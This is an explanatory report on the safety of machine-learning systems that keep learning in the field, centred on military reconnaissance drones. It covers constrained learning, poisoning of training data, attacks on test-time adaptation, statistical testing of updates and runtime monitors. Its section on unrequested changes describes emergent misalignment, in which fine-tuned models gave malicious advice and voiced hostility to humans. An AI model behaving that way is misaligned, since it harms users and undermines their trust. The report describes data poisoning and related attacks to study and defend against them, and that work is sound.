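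Constrained methods instead put a limit on the harm done while learning. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, whose work first appeared in 2025, apply such a limit to systems that adapt without changing their parameters. The network receives a record of its earlier attempts as an extra input, and training in many environments teaches it to use that record to do better next time. They define the goal as

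$$\max_{\theta}\; E\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C_k] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } k$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $G_k$ is the reward in attempt $k$, $C_k$ is the cost, such as the number of collisions, and $\delta$ is a budget the user chooses. During training, a penalty applies only to attempts that go over budget, and it grows as long as any attempt's average cost exceeds the budget.

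In one test, an agent had to find a goal on a grid of 81 squares, 25 of which held obstacles. It could sense only its own position, so it discovered obstacles by stepping on them. Most obstacles were near the centre during training and near the edge during testing. Over repeated attempts, the agent's rewards rose and its costs fell. Nearly all attempts stayed within the cost budget, and the agent took more risks when that budget was larger.

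The method limits only the expected cost, so a system with a budget of 5 complies if half its attempts cost nothing and half cost 10. The agent still hits obstacles, but fewer of them. Moeini and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their training rule settles on the best policy within the budget, but the evidence that the limit holds in unfamiliar environments comes from simulations. They state that the method does not eliminate risk, particularly from adversaries or hazards left out of the model. The method also needs a cost signal, and a drone that misidentifies a truck may never receive one.

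Another option is to hand over control before the mistake happens. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, trained several networks to predict what would follow from each action. Their system calculates a risk score

$$F = \beta\,\hat{c} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}$$

from the predicted chance of a safety violation $\hat{c}$ and the networks' uncertainty $\hat{\sigma}$, with $\beta$ setting the balance between them. When $F$ passes a threshold, an expert takes over, and the system later learns from what the expert did. The threshold drops when recent predictions have been poor, so the expert steps in sooner in unfamiliar surroundings.

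They tested the trained policies in 100 simulated scenes based on recorded traffic, with other drivers made more dangerous. The policies still crashed in 13.2% of scenes, compared with 43.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. In a separate test, where the route changed partway through training, the expert was a policy that had already trained on the new route. A drone at a new front has no such expert, though it could call its human operator if the radio link holds and the operator isn't busy with another drone.

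### Changes nobody asked for

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that has little to do with the new data. The best-known evidence comes from language models. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken a model's trained refusal to help with dangerous requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment.

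In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) found a similar effect in a model that answers questions about pictures. They fine-tuned it on photos of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it about unrelated everyday pictures. Another model rated the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average was 1.4 before fine-tuning, 39.1 when a tenth of the training data was harmful, and 70.7 when all of it was. The paper reports the same 39.1 and margin of error for a different experiment with fewer trainable parameters, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

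In that second experiment, the model scored only 1.2 on questions without pictures, so a text-only safety check would have missed the problem. Further training on harmless examples reduced the bad behaviour more than adjusting the model's internal signals during use did, but neither eliminated it.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) by training a language model on risky financial advice. Further training on about 40 examples of sound advice seemed to correct the model, and even to protect it when they repeated the risky training. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the protection disappeared and the quick correction largely did too. A repair can therefore appear to work for reasons unrelated to safety. They studied only one base model in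 detail. A standard test of how models respond to harmful requests also detected little of the change, because the misbehaviour appeared mainly in answers to innocent questions.

These findings don't transfer directly to most military systems, because vehicle detectors and flight controllers, for example, have no trained refusals to lose. The findings matter more for vision-language-action models, many of which are built from models that connect images with text. Even for these models, the available evidence mostly concerns lost abilities. Gulati and Raval tested a model that only answered questions and did not steer anything.

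*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) describes a severe loss of this kind. A general model's score on a test of visual understanding fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot movements. The test asks yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, so guessing would score far higher, and the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing general picture questions with the robot data in equal parts did not prevent the decline. *Actions as Language* (2025) calls such mixing the most common effective strategy, but adds that finding the right ratio takes many training runs and real-world tests.

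Robots trained this way might move well but still misunderstand an unusual instruction or scene. The reconnaissance drone is more likely to show the side effects already seen in fine-tuned detectors, such as false reports of targets in unfamiliar scenes. To find these side effects, the team has to test behavior it didn't intend to change.

### A fleet of different machines

If 50 drones leave base with the same software and each one learns on three flights a day, the fleet can produce 150 new versions daily. These versions can differ because one drone may have flown over snow and another over a burning town. Testers can no longer examine one version and apply the result to all of them, and an operator who knows how one drone behaves may misjudge the next. If a drone crashes, the only copy of the software that flew it may be lost.

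Averaging the parameters doesn't reliably merge the versions. Suppose a small model multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and the correct overall factor is 4. One drone has learned $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, and another has learned $a = 4$ and $b = 1$. Both models are correct, but averaging them sets $a$ and $b$ to 2.5, which gives a factor of 6.25. Federated training limits this problem by returning every unit to the same shared model after each round, before the versions have drifted far apart.

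The simplest remedy is to restore the common version at every landing, keep the recordings and let people decide which lessons should go into the next release. This turns on-board learning back into field retraining between flights. If a drone has to keep what it learned, storing it in a small separate file leaves the tested network unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues find that changes kept outside the main parameters are easier to inspect and reverse, though there is still no agreed way to audit them.

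Some variety among drones may be useful, because identical drones share blind spots and can all miss the same newly painted truck. An army can get this variety by deploying two or three versions it has tested.

### When conditions change faster than a system can learn

All these remedies take time. If retraining takes six days and the enemy repaints its trucks every 14 days, the detector is out of date at least 43% of the time. If the enemy repaints them every five days, each update arrives after the next repaint.

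Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, argued in July 2026 that this race should count as a safety limit in its own right. A situation may be unsafe for a system simply because the system cannot learn to handle it in time. The proposed method summarises current conditions as a list of numbers, predicts how far that list will move in the near future and compares the distance $A$ with a limit $C$:

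$$\rho = \frac{A}{C}$$

Developers set $C$ from earlier training, based on the sizes of change the system recovered from quickly enough. If $\rho$ is above 1, the software lowers the risk it will accept. For example, if the forecast change is 3 and $C$ is 2, $\rho$ is 1.5. A car that normally accepts actions with a predicted risk of up to 0.30 might then accept only those up to 0.20, and replace anything riskier with the safest action available.

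The evidence so far comes from a simulated car merging onto a motorway, in traffic whose behaviour could change at every step. Protecting the car reduced the share of unsafe moments in the 1,000 steps after a change from 6.9% to 4.4%. Traffic changed on about half of all steps, however, so each 1,000-step period included about 500 more changes. The unprotected car did no better later on (7.0%), which suggests that the test measured general caution more than recovery from a single change. In the later period, blocking risky actions worked better alone than when combined with changes to how the car learned (3.1% against 4.0%). Tomashevskiy does not fully report how well the cars did their task, so some of the improvement in safety could come from cars moving less.

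The principle is still sound, but its weak point in war is the forecast, because an enemy can deliberately make a change unlike any in the training record. The limit $C$ also describes changes from which the system has recovered before, so it is little help in judging a new kind of change.

In a September 2026 review, Nguyen and colleagues propose a different way to slow learning down. They say each update to a humanoid robot should be small, pass a trial in simulation, leave protected safety skills no worse and stay consistent with the operators' aims. People should also be able to pause the learning or restore an earlier version at any time. They know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces the rule about protected skills. Simulation trials also become less reliable as the robot's joints wear out, because the simulated body no longer matches the real one. A drone with a bent propeller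 arm would have the same problem.

### The cost of standing still

Switching learning off avoids these failures but leaves the system with an aging model. Nguyen and colleagues argue that frozen models become less useful as surroundings, tasks and the machine itself change, though they don't measure how fast. Project Maven's reported trouble with snow shows how much a change in conditions can degrade the performance of a model that hasn't been adapted to it. Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't help in this case, because every earlier version is even older.

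One advantage of a frozen model is that any change in its performance must come from outside the software. People can label a fresh sample of images every week, measure the decline once and apply the result to every drone running the same version in similar conditions.

Whether it is riskier to freeze a system or let it keep learning depends largely on how quickly someone notices a failure. Suppose a frozen detector loses one percentage point of accuracy a week and gets a full update every four weeks, so that on average it is 1.5 points below its best. A detector that learns on board keeps up with the changes, but each week it has a 2% chance of a breakdown that lowers its accuracy by 50 points until someone restores it. If operators notice within a week, the average loss is about 1 point, which is better than the frozen detector. If they take ten weeks, the average loss is about 8 points.

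## How can an enemy exploit a system that learns in the field?

An opponent who understands how a system learns can cause failures on purpose and choose ones that operators are slow to notice. A detector with fixed parameters can also be deceived, but each trick affects only the images that contain it. If Russian crews paint zebra stripes on a truck, for example, a drone may miss that truck. A detector that trains on footage that includes such trucks can learn something false and then make mistakes about undisguised vehicles too.

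### From fooling a model to teaching it

The enemy might put an inflatable tank beside the snowy road. If the drone marks it as a tank and the army fires at it, the army wastes a weapon. This deception happens when the model is used and doesn't change the model.

The footage may then go back to base for field retraining. If a labeller accepts the box marked "tank", the next model learns to classify inflatable tanks as real ones. Placing misleading data where a system will learn from it is called data poisoning. The mistake reaches every drone that receives the update, and it lasts until someone corrects the label and retrains the model.

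When a drone learns on board, no person labels the data, so an enemy has to fool only the model. A drone that trains on its own confident answers could reinforce a mistake within seconds. An enemy who lines a road with decoys also controls the mix of vehicles in each batch, which influences how the model drifts. Restoring the original parameters at landing removes this damage, but it doesn't remove errors from poisoned retraining data, because the restored version already contains them.

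Adaptive controllers have a related weakness. They correct themselves using measured motion, so an enemy who forges satellite-navigation signals could feed them false errors.

In 2016, users quickly changed the behaviour of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, by talking to it. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, cites Tay as one of four cases of corrupted data, none of them from a battlefield.

### Evidence from the battlefield

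Militaries commonly try to deceive systems at the moment of use. In 2023, photographs showed Russian aircraft with tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane, according to RFE/RL. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported in November on mannequins in Russian trenches. Russia also sends unarmed drones with radar reflectors that imitate armed ones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that these decoys made up half of the swarms launched at Ukraine.

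Public sources appear to contain no confirmed case of decoys or camouflage entering a military training set and damaging a model. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since an army would have good reason to hide such a failure and might not know its cause. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and now runs a decoy company, calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers a proposal, "not an observed result". He also notes that a system trained on confirmed examples can learn to recognise a known fake. An inflatable tank in the training data therefore helps the detector if it is labelled "decoy" but harms it if it is labelled "tank".

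False scenes could enter a system through its training footage. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, which would take one person 57 years to watch without a break.

Military writers are interested in both deception and poisoning. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise in which one side used decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at the fakes, gave away its own positions, and lost more than half of its fire units. The fakes deceived a system while it was in use, but Chinese military publications also discuss slipping corrupted examples into an opponent's data.

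Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' training data. He cites no case of anyone doing this. He acknowledges that a corrupted system might harm civilians and that the adversary could then blame the United States. Bresnick and Probasco warn in *The Data Is the Target* (2026) that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, which would also affect civilians who use the data.

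### Why small datasets are easier to poison

One mislabelled image makes up 5% of a set of 20 but only 0.01% of a set of 10,000. This matters most for methods that rely directly on a few examples, such as those that compare class averages.

In the earlier example, the software correctly labelled a half-hidden tank with values of 0.6 for tracks and 0.3 for side windows, because it was closer to the tank average than to the truck average of (0.2, 0.7). If two of the operators' five images labelled "truck" actually show typical tanks, at (0.8, 0.1), the truck average moves to (0.44, 0.46). The half-hidden tank is then 0.23 from the truck average and 0.28 from the tank average, so the software calls it a truck. With 2,500 truck images, the same two mistakes would move the average by less than 0.001.

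A large dataset gives less protection against a narrowly aimed attack. A set of 10,000 images might include only ten trucks with a particular marking. If all ten are mislabeled, the error affects 0.1% of the set but everything the model learns about that marking. Accuracy on ordinary images may hardly change. INSS notes that small manipulations of Wikipedia and of LAION, a huge public collection of captioned images, can enter the training data of large models. Developers who fine-tune a public model on 20 clean images could therefore still inherit the effects of poisoned data.

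### Attacks on models that adapt in use

Experiments on test-time adaptation show that a few malicious images can make a model mislabel a harmless one, under conditions that favour the attacker. Wu and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on batches of 200 images. In each trial, the attacker tried to make the model give one harmless image a particular wrong label. When ten images in the batch (5%) were malicious, the attack succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials on ImageNet-C, the collection of artificially damaged photos. On a collection of smaller photos with only ten classes, the attack succeeded about a quarter of the time with the same share of malicious images.

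Other attacks aimed to raise the model's overall error rate. When 10% of the ImageNet-C images were malicious, the error rate on the rest rose from below 50% to 70% or more. These attacks worked mainly through the averages that the model recomputes for each batch, so much of the harm would probably disappear with the next clean batch, although changes to the model's parameters last longer.

The attackers in these tests knew the model's current parameters and could see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knew only the original model and could not see other users' images. The table gives the percentage of harmless images that each method got wrong without poisoning and under the most damaging attack they tried, with the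 poison spread evenly over the stream.

| Method | Small photos, clean | Small photos, poisoned | ImageNet-C, clean | ImageNet-C, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8 | 43.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Tent | 19.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 63.0 | 68.8 |

Su and colleagues concluded that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work had suggested. Their results support this for CoTTA, which changes its teacher network slowly, but much less for Tent, which makes the model more confident. On ImageNet-C, even a poisoned Tent made slightly fewer mistakes than the unadapted model, because the images were so badly damaged that the unadapted model failed on most of them. On the small photos, however, a poisoned Tent did far worse than the unadapted model.

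Later attacks are harder to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack meant to change the model's answers only for images that carried a chosen mark. This attacker also had no access to other people's images and did not know the adaptation method. The attack worked about 90% of the time, while answers for unmarked images stayed close to normal, so an operator watching for a sudden flood of "civilian" labels would have seen little.

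In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), the accuracy of the adaptation method Tent fell to about 5% under an attack prepared on a different model, and below 3% under a stronger attack. A protective wrapper that uses randomly altered versions of each image remained effective against both.

These experiments mostly concern an online service to which many people send images. A drone uses its own camera, so an enemy can't normally alter individual pixels and has to change the scene. Paint or a decoy must work from different distances and angles, and in changing light, which probably makes precise attacks much harder. But the enemy may control far more than 5% of what the drone records. At 25 frames a second, 200 consecutive frames cover eight seconds, and a single decoy could appear in all of them.

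The assumption that the attacker knows the original model is realistic. Many Ukrainian firms start from public vision models, and an enemy can recover other models from crashed drones.

If drones share what they learn, one misled drone can affect the rest. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies this threat for devices that adapt to their own data and exchange updates. If a server gives extra weight to a drone with 20 snow images so that the fleet learns about snow, 20 poisoned images would get the same extra weight.

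### What the defences cost

Misleading data planted by an enemy can look just like data from a real change in conditions. A filter that rejects unusual images might keep a strange decoy out of the training data, but it might also stop the detector from learning to recognise the enemy's new paint. Most defences therefore slow adaptation, and some slow it most when conditions change quickly.

Developers can record where each image came from, who labelled it and how it reached the training set. If they later learn that the enemy had filled a road with decoys, they can remove all the footage from that road. Checking these records takes time, and strict rules would exclude some fresh material, such as the social-media footage that Ukrainian companies use. A trusted drone can also send back an unaltered recording of a fake tank, and the records would not reveal that the tank was fake.

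Software can search the training data for suspicious examples, but attackers can adapt to the search. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter for poisoned pairs of images and text. The filter caught all the poisoned examples from one type of attack at first, but only about 13% after the attacker varied the wording, and the attack still worked. The filter held up better against some other attacks.

Robust statistics limit the influence of extreme examples. Suppose three genuine trucks have track values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two mislabelled tanks have 0.8. The average is 0.44, but the median, or middle value, is 0.3. A third mislabelled tank with the same value would raise the median to 0.55, because half the examples would then be false. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) seeks guarantees for few-shot learning when an attacker can change a fixed number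 of labelled examples in any way. A drawback of the median is that it also largely ignores genuine examples in the minority, such as two trucks of a new tracked type among the five.

*MedBN* (2024) applies the idea to test-time adaptation by replacing the averages in normalisation layers with medians. Nguyen and Nguyen found that their attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against it. Wu and colleagues instead blended the recomputed averages with those from the original training. Accuracy on damaged images began to fall only when the original averages had more than 60% of the weight. Blending, combined with keeping only the original averages in some layers, cut the attack's success by about 50%, though adding more malicious images could still overcome this defence. Blending also makes the model adapt less to new conditions. In the earlier brightness example, a blend with 60% of the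 weight on farmland gives an average of 60 instead of the 90 measured in snow, so a snowy scene still registers as unusually bright.

Another defence limits how much one batch can change the model. Under attack, one simple method made errors on 54% to 74% of small photos. Su and colleagues reduced this to about 20%, close to the error level without poisoning, by making the method ignore images it was uncertain about, compare altered copies of each image and update a slow-moving average of its parameters. Slow averaging also cut the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's newer attack to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack brought it back up to 41%. Ignoring uncertain images hardly helped against this attack, because the model was more confident about the malicious images than about the harmless ones.

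Slow averaging can also take up much of a flight. If each update moves the model a thousandth of the way towards a new setting, it needs about 690 updates to get halfway. With 64 images per update and 25 frames a second, that takes half an hour, and a small drone may have landed by then.

Operators can catch a poisoned update before installing it by testing it on held-back images that the enemy could not influence. Images from the same road as the training images may contain the same decoys, so the test set should include vehicles identified in some other way, such as by inspection on the ground. Even a test on clean images can miss an attack that affects only vehicles with a particular mark. If the operators hold back five of their 20 labelled images, a model that gets 30% of vehicles wrong still has a 17% chance of getting all five right. Collecting more test images would make the test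 more reliable but delay the update.

People can also review the labels. Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that a human easily sees through dazzle paint that confuses a classifier, although a good inflatable tank may fool both. A small dataset is easier to review, since one person spending a minute per image can check 20 images in 20 minutes. Checking 5 million frames at ten seconds each would take one person about seven years of full-time work, so reviewers have to rely on samples, which can easily miss ten bad images. Nobody reviews what a drone learns during flight unless the drone stores its proposed changes and waits for someone to approve them.

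## How can an updated system be shown to be safe enough to use?

A detector can learn something useful from 20 labelled images, but showing that it is safe takes more than 20. The rarer errors have to be, the more tests a team needs, however few examples the model learned from. A unit that fine-tunes its detector in an afternoon may therefore need weeks to test whether it is safe enough to use.

### What a perfect score on 20 images means

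Suppose the drone's operators collect 20 more labelled images of vehicles in snow, keep them out of training, and find that the updated detector gets all of them right. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{20}$. The usual upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

A detector that gets 14% of vehicles wrong would still pass all 20 tests one time in 20. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that "95% confidence" in such a limit means that a detector worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that this detector has a 95% chance of being better than the limit.

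| Independent trials | Errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |
| 473 | 1 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

With no errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The first row matters because operators care about some errors more than others. If only five of the 20 test images show civilian vehicles, a detector that marks 45% of civilian vehicles as military could still get a perfect score.

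Good models can also fail these tests. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. A force that wants such a detector to pass most of the time needs a longer test that allows a few errors.

No practical amount of testing is enough for the rarest failures. Zhao and colleagues give one death in 10 billion miles as a plausible target for self-driving cars. Showing this from driving records alone would take about 30 billion miles without a death, and the robotaxi company Waymo had driven a little over 20 million when their paper was written. By contrast, a limit of 14% may be good enough for a scouting drone if a person checks every report before acting on it.

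### Why more frames are not more tests

At 25 frames a second, a drone's camera records 299 frames in 12 seconds. They don't count as 299 trials, because a detector that recognises a truck in one frame will almost certainly recognise it in the next. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such data are worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of frames, $m$ is the number of frames per vehicle, and $r$ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same vehicle. If the operators film 20 vehicles for 100 frames each and $r$ is 0.9, the 2,000 frames provide about as much evidence as 22 independent trials. If the system makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is then about 13%, rather than the 0.15% that 2,000 independent trials would give.

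The 20 vehicles may not be independent either, for example if they all stood on the same road on the same bright morning. Counting flights, places and days is safer than counting images.

### Test sets that wear out

Developers rarely test a single version. Suppose they train ten, each of which would identify 85% of vehicles correctly in the long run, and test them all on the same 20 images. If the results were independent, there would be an 85% chance that at least one version got 19 or 20 right. The developers would pick that version and report a score of 95% or more, although it is no better than the other nine.

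Choosing each new version in light of earlier results makes this worse. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who proposed 50 updates to a model and tested each on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so no update could improve it. The developer learned only whether each update passed, and kept changing the model in the directions that had passed. An ordinary test, designed to wrongly approve a given update at most 10% of the time, approved at least one inferior model in 75% of the simulations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the final model seemed to have improved by at least 0.02 but was on average 0.025 worse than the original.

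This simulated developer was trying to exploit the test, which real ones seldom do. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) examines a more ordinary case, in which a team accepts every update that scores better on its validation data. Across five collections of datasets, many of them medical, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates did no better than the old model on fresh data. Of the updates that seemed to gain half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that seemed to gain more than two points.

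Some evidence suggests that a reused test set can still show which models are better. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes studies in which researchers built new test sets for image benchmarks that the field had reused for years. Scores fell, but the models that did best on the old sets generally did best on the new ones. One explanation, as the title suggests, is that successive models make many of the same mistakes, so trying another one gives the developer fewer chances to score well by luck. But those benchmarks have thousands of test images. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the guarantee from a test set disappears once the number of models chosen from its results reaches the number of test examples, so a 20-image set would lose its guarantee after 20 rounds of choosing a model.

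The safest remedy is to use a fresh test set for every update, but this takes many labelled examples. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the number needed. Under this formula, measuring the accuracy of ten successive versions to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence in all ten results together, takes about 12,000 labelled examples in total.

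Developers can test more updates on the same test set if they limit what they learn from it. Feng and colleagues reveal only whether an update passed, and raise the standard of proof as the number of attempts grows. The simplest such correction is so strict that it also rejects good updates. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and 15 planned tests, it approved two updates on average. A method that required the developer to write down in advance how the model would be updated approved an average of 5.5, with the same limit on mistakes. An army that retrains on a fixed schedule with a fixed recipe could use this method, though it would still need hundreds of test images. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers another method that allows very many checks on the same data, but Feng and colleagues point out that such methods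 need extremely large test sets.

### Testing for what the update may have broken

Tests on old conditions take less work than tests on new ones, because the labelled images already exist. Re-running these old tests after an update is called regression testing. It would show, for example, whether a detector that has learned to find trucks in snow can still find them on farmland. An average over all the old images can hide a drop in accuracy on some of them, so testers have to check each important condition and class separately, such as night flights or ambulances.

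Whether a harmful update is accepted depends heavily on what the test must prove. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare two rules. The first accepts an update unless the test proves harm. The second accepts it only if the test proves that any harm is within a set tolerance. Suppose an update lowers the detection rate at night by 20 percentage points, the tolerance is 5 points, and the test is small, with a standard error of 10 points. The first rule accepts this update 56% of the time and the second 0.08% of the time. Under the first rule, a smaller, noisier test makes a bad update more likely to pass.

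Zhang and colleagues also simulated a model with 32 conditions and 512 test examples for each. The update slightly exceeded the permitted loss in one condition and improved the other 31. The first rule allowed the update in 99.7% of trials, and the second, stricter rule allowed it in 2.6%. But the stricter rule needs a lot of data to approve any update. When the team applied it to real models that read handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time, even when an update had improved average accuracy.

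Developers can reduce the work by confining an update to a small part of the model, such as a separate file that the drone loads only in winter. All the evidence about the summer detector still holds, but it doesn't apply to the winter version. The winter version needs its own tests because changing 1% of the parameters can change any of the model's answers. Whatever decides when to load it also needs testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the same version of the software. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that teams can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a system, but need new evidence about a model's outputs once the model has changed materially.

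### What simulation can add

A simulator can render 3,000 snowy scenes overnight, with a correct label for every vehicle. If the detector makes no errors on them, its error rate on simulated snow is probably below 0.1%. To apply that figure to real snow, evaluators need evidence that the detector behaves the same way on real and simulated scenes.

The operators could collect this evidence by recreating each of their 20 real images in the simulator and comparing the detector's outputs on each pair. Even if the outputs matched in all 20 pairs, they could still differ in up to 14% of scenes, by the same arithmetic as before. Without more real images, simulation can't support a claim much stronger than the real images alone would. Simulation is more useful for finding failures. If the detector misses every simulated truck that has snow on its bonnet, the operators know which real trucks to photograph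 next.

Developers can rely more on simulation when they understand the process being simulated. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) tested software that analyses data and keeps revising its own rules. The software exceeded its error limit in all 20 runs when the researchers accepted any revision that improved its results, but never when they checked each revision against simulated datasets. These checks used 447 million datasets, and the software ended up with only 82% of the statistical power of an ideal version. Datasets with known statistical properties are also much easier to simulate convincingly than battlefield objects such as a snow-covered howitzer.

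### Carrying old evidence into new conditions

A drone's record of 1,000 missions without failure seems to be some evidence that it will be reliable on a new front. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much such evidence should count. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven safely through a city's winter and now has to drive there in summer. The assessors want to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 traffic scenarios. Before counting any driving, they are 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

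Many detailed sets of beliefs fit these few statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. With 200 scenarios in summer and none in winter, the assessors can be 84.4% confident that the car meets the target. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have added as much confidence, so each scenario from the old winter conditions was worth roughly an eighth of one from the new summer conditions. Further winter driving would add less and less.

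The reconnaissance drone is moving the other way, from summer farmland to snow. Nobody could reasonably be 90% confident that snow is no harder, and without that confidence the old missions are much weaker evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that the software stays the same, and leave updates to future work. An army that moves a drone and retrains its detector at the same time changes both the environment and the software, the two things that made the old evidence relevant. Medical research faces a similar limit. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing patient data from trials of earlier versions, but warns that even a new scanner can make the old data unrepresentative.

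### Noticing unfamiliar conditions in use

No test before release covers everything a drone will meet, so engineers add an out-of-distribution detector that flags unfamiliar images during flight. One type measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images and raises an alarm beyond a set distance. Another raises an alarm when the model's confidence is low. The second type helps little when a model is confident but wrong, as the US Air Force's missile classifier was.

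The threshold is a compromise between missing unfamiliar images and raising false alarms. If 5% of familiar frames trigger an alarm, a camera running at 25 frames a second produces 75 false alarms a minute. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce this number but delay the response. Hodge and colleagues consider a missed unfamiliar image worse than a false alarm in safety-critical systems, but add that too many false alarms slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it.

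In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar images in every case. The task is difficult because developers train the software only on familiar images, while unfamiliar ones could be anything. One obstacle is overlap, as when a familiar transport truck and an unfamiliar launcher look the same under their covers. Detection can be impossible even without overlap, for example when a model of limited capacity has to handle infinitely many possible images.

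Fang and colleagues also found that a suitable method can learn to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones if the two always differ by some minimum amount. A detector trained on summer farmland should therefore flag a snowfield. It is much less certain to flag a new model of howitzer that resembles an old one, and the team considers the theory of such close cases an open question. They conclude that developers should not expect one method to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that, under a weaker definition of learning, detection becomes learnable in several of the cases the team had ruled out, but not in all of them.

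Unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones are easier to recognise when developers can name what they are looking for. Hodge and colleagues describe a model trained on images and text that recognised such images with over 90% accuracy. It needed the names of the unfamiliar classes, so it could help an army watch for a launcher only if the army had already heard of it.

An out-of-distribution alarm can go off when there is no danger. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which may become very uncertain under a black one even though the colour doesn't affect obstacle avoidance. The model can also be wrong without setting off the alarm. Hodge and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a large pretrained model can make out-of-distribution detection less reliable, so testers have to check the alarm again after each update.

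### A simple controller that can take over

An alarm is useful only if it triggers a safe response. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks a complicated controller's planned actions and switches to a simpler controller before the vehicle reaches a dangerous state. Engineers can often prove that the simple controller works, even though they can't prove much about a large neural network. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a system that brings a car to a safe stop. It may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

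Suppose a drone must never cross a boundary. It flies at up to 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs up to $15^2/(2\times5) = 22.5$ metres to stop. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, the drone covers up to another 3 metres. The monitor therefore has to take over at least 25.5 metres from the boundary. A system described by Hodge and colleagues does a more elaborate version of this calculation. It works out in real time which states a vehicle could soon reach and switches to a safety controller if any are unsafe.

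Because the calculation doesn't depend on what the neural network has learned, developers can retrain the network every week, or let it learn in flight, without proving again that the drone stays inside the boundary. This makes runtime assurance one of the few ways to limit the harm from on-board learning, where nobody tests the new version first. The proof still depends on physical values such as the braking rate. If ice on the propellers halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the drone needs 48 metres to stop, and a monitor set for 25.5 metres would act too late.

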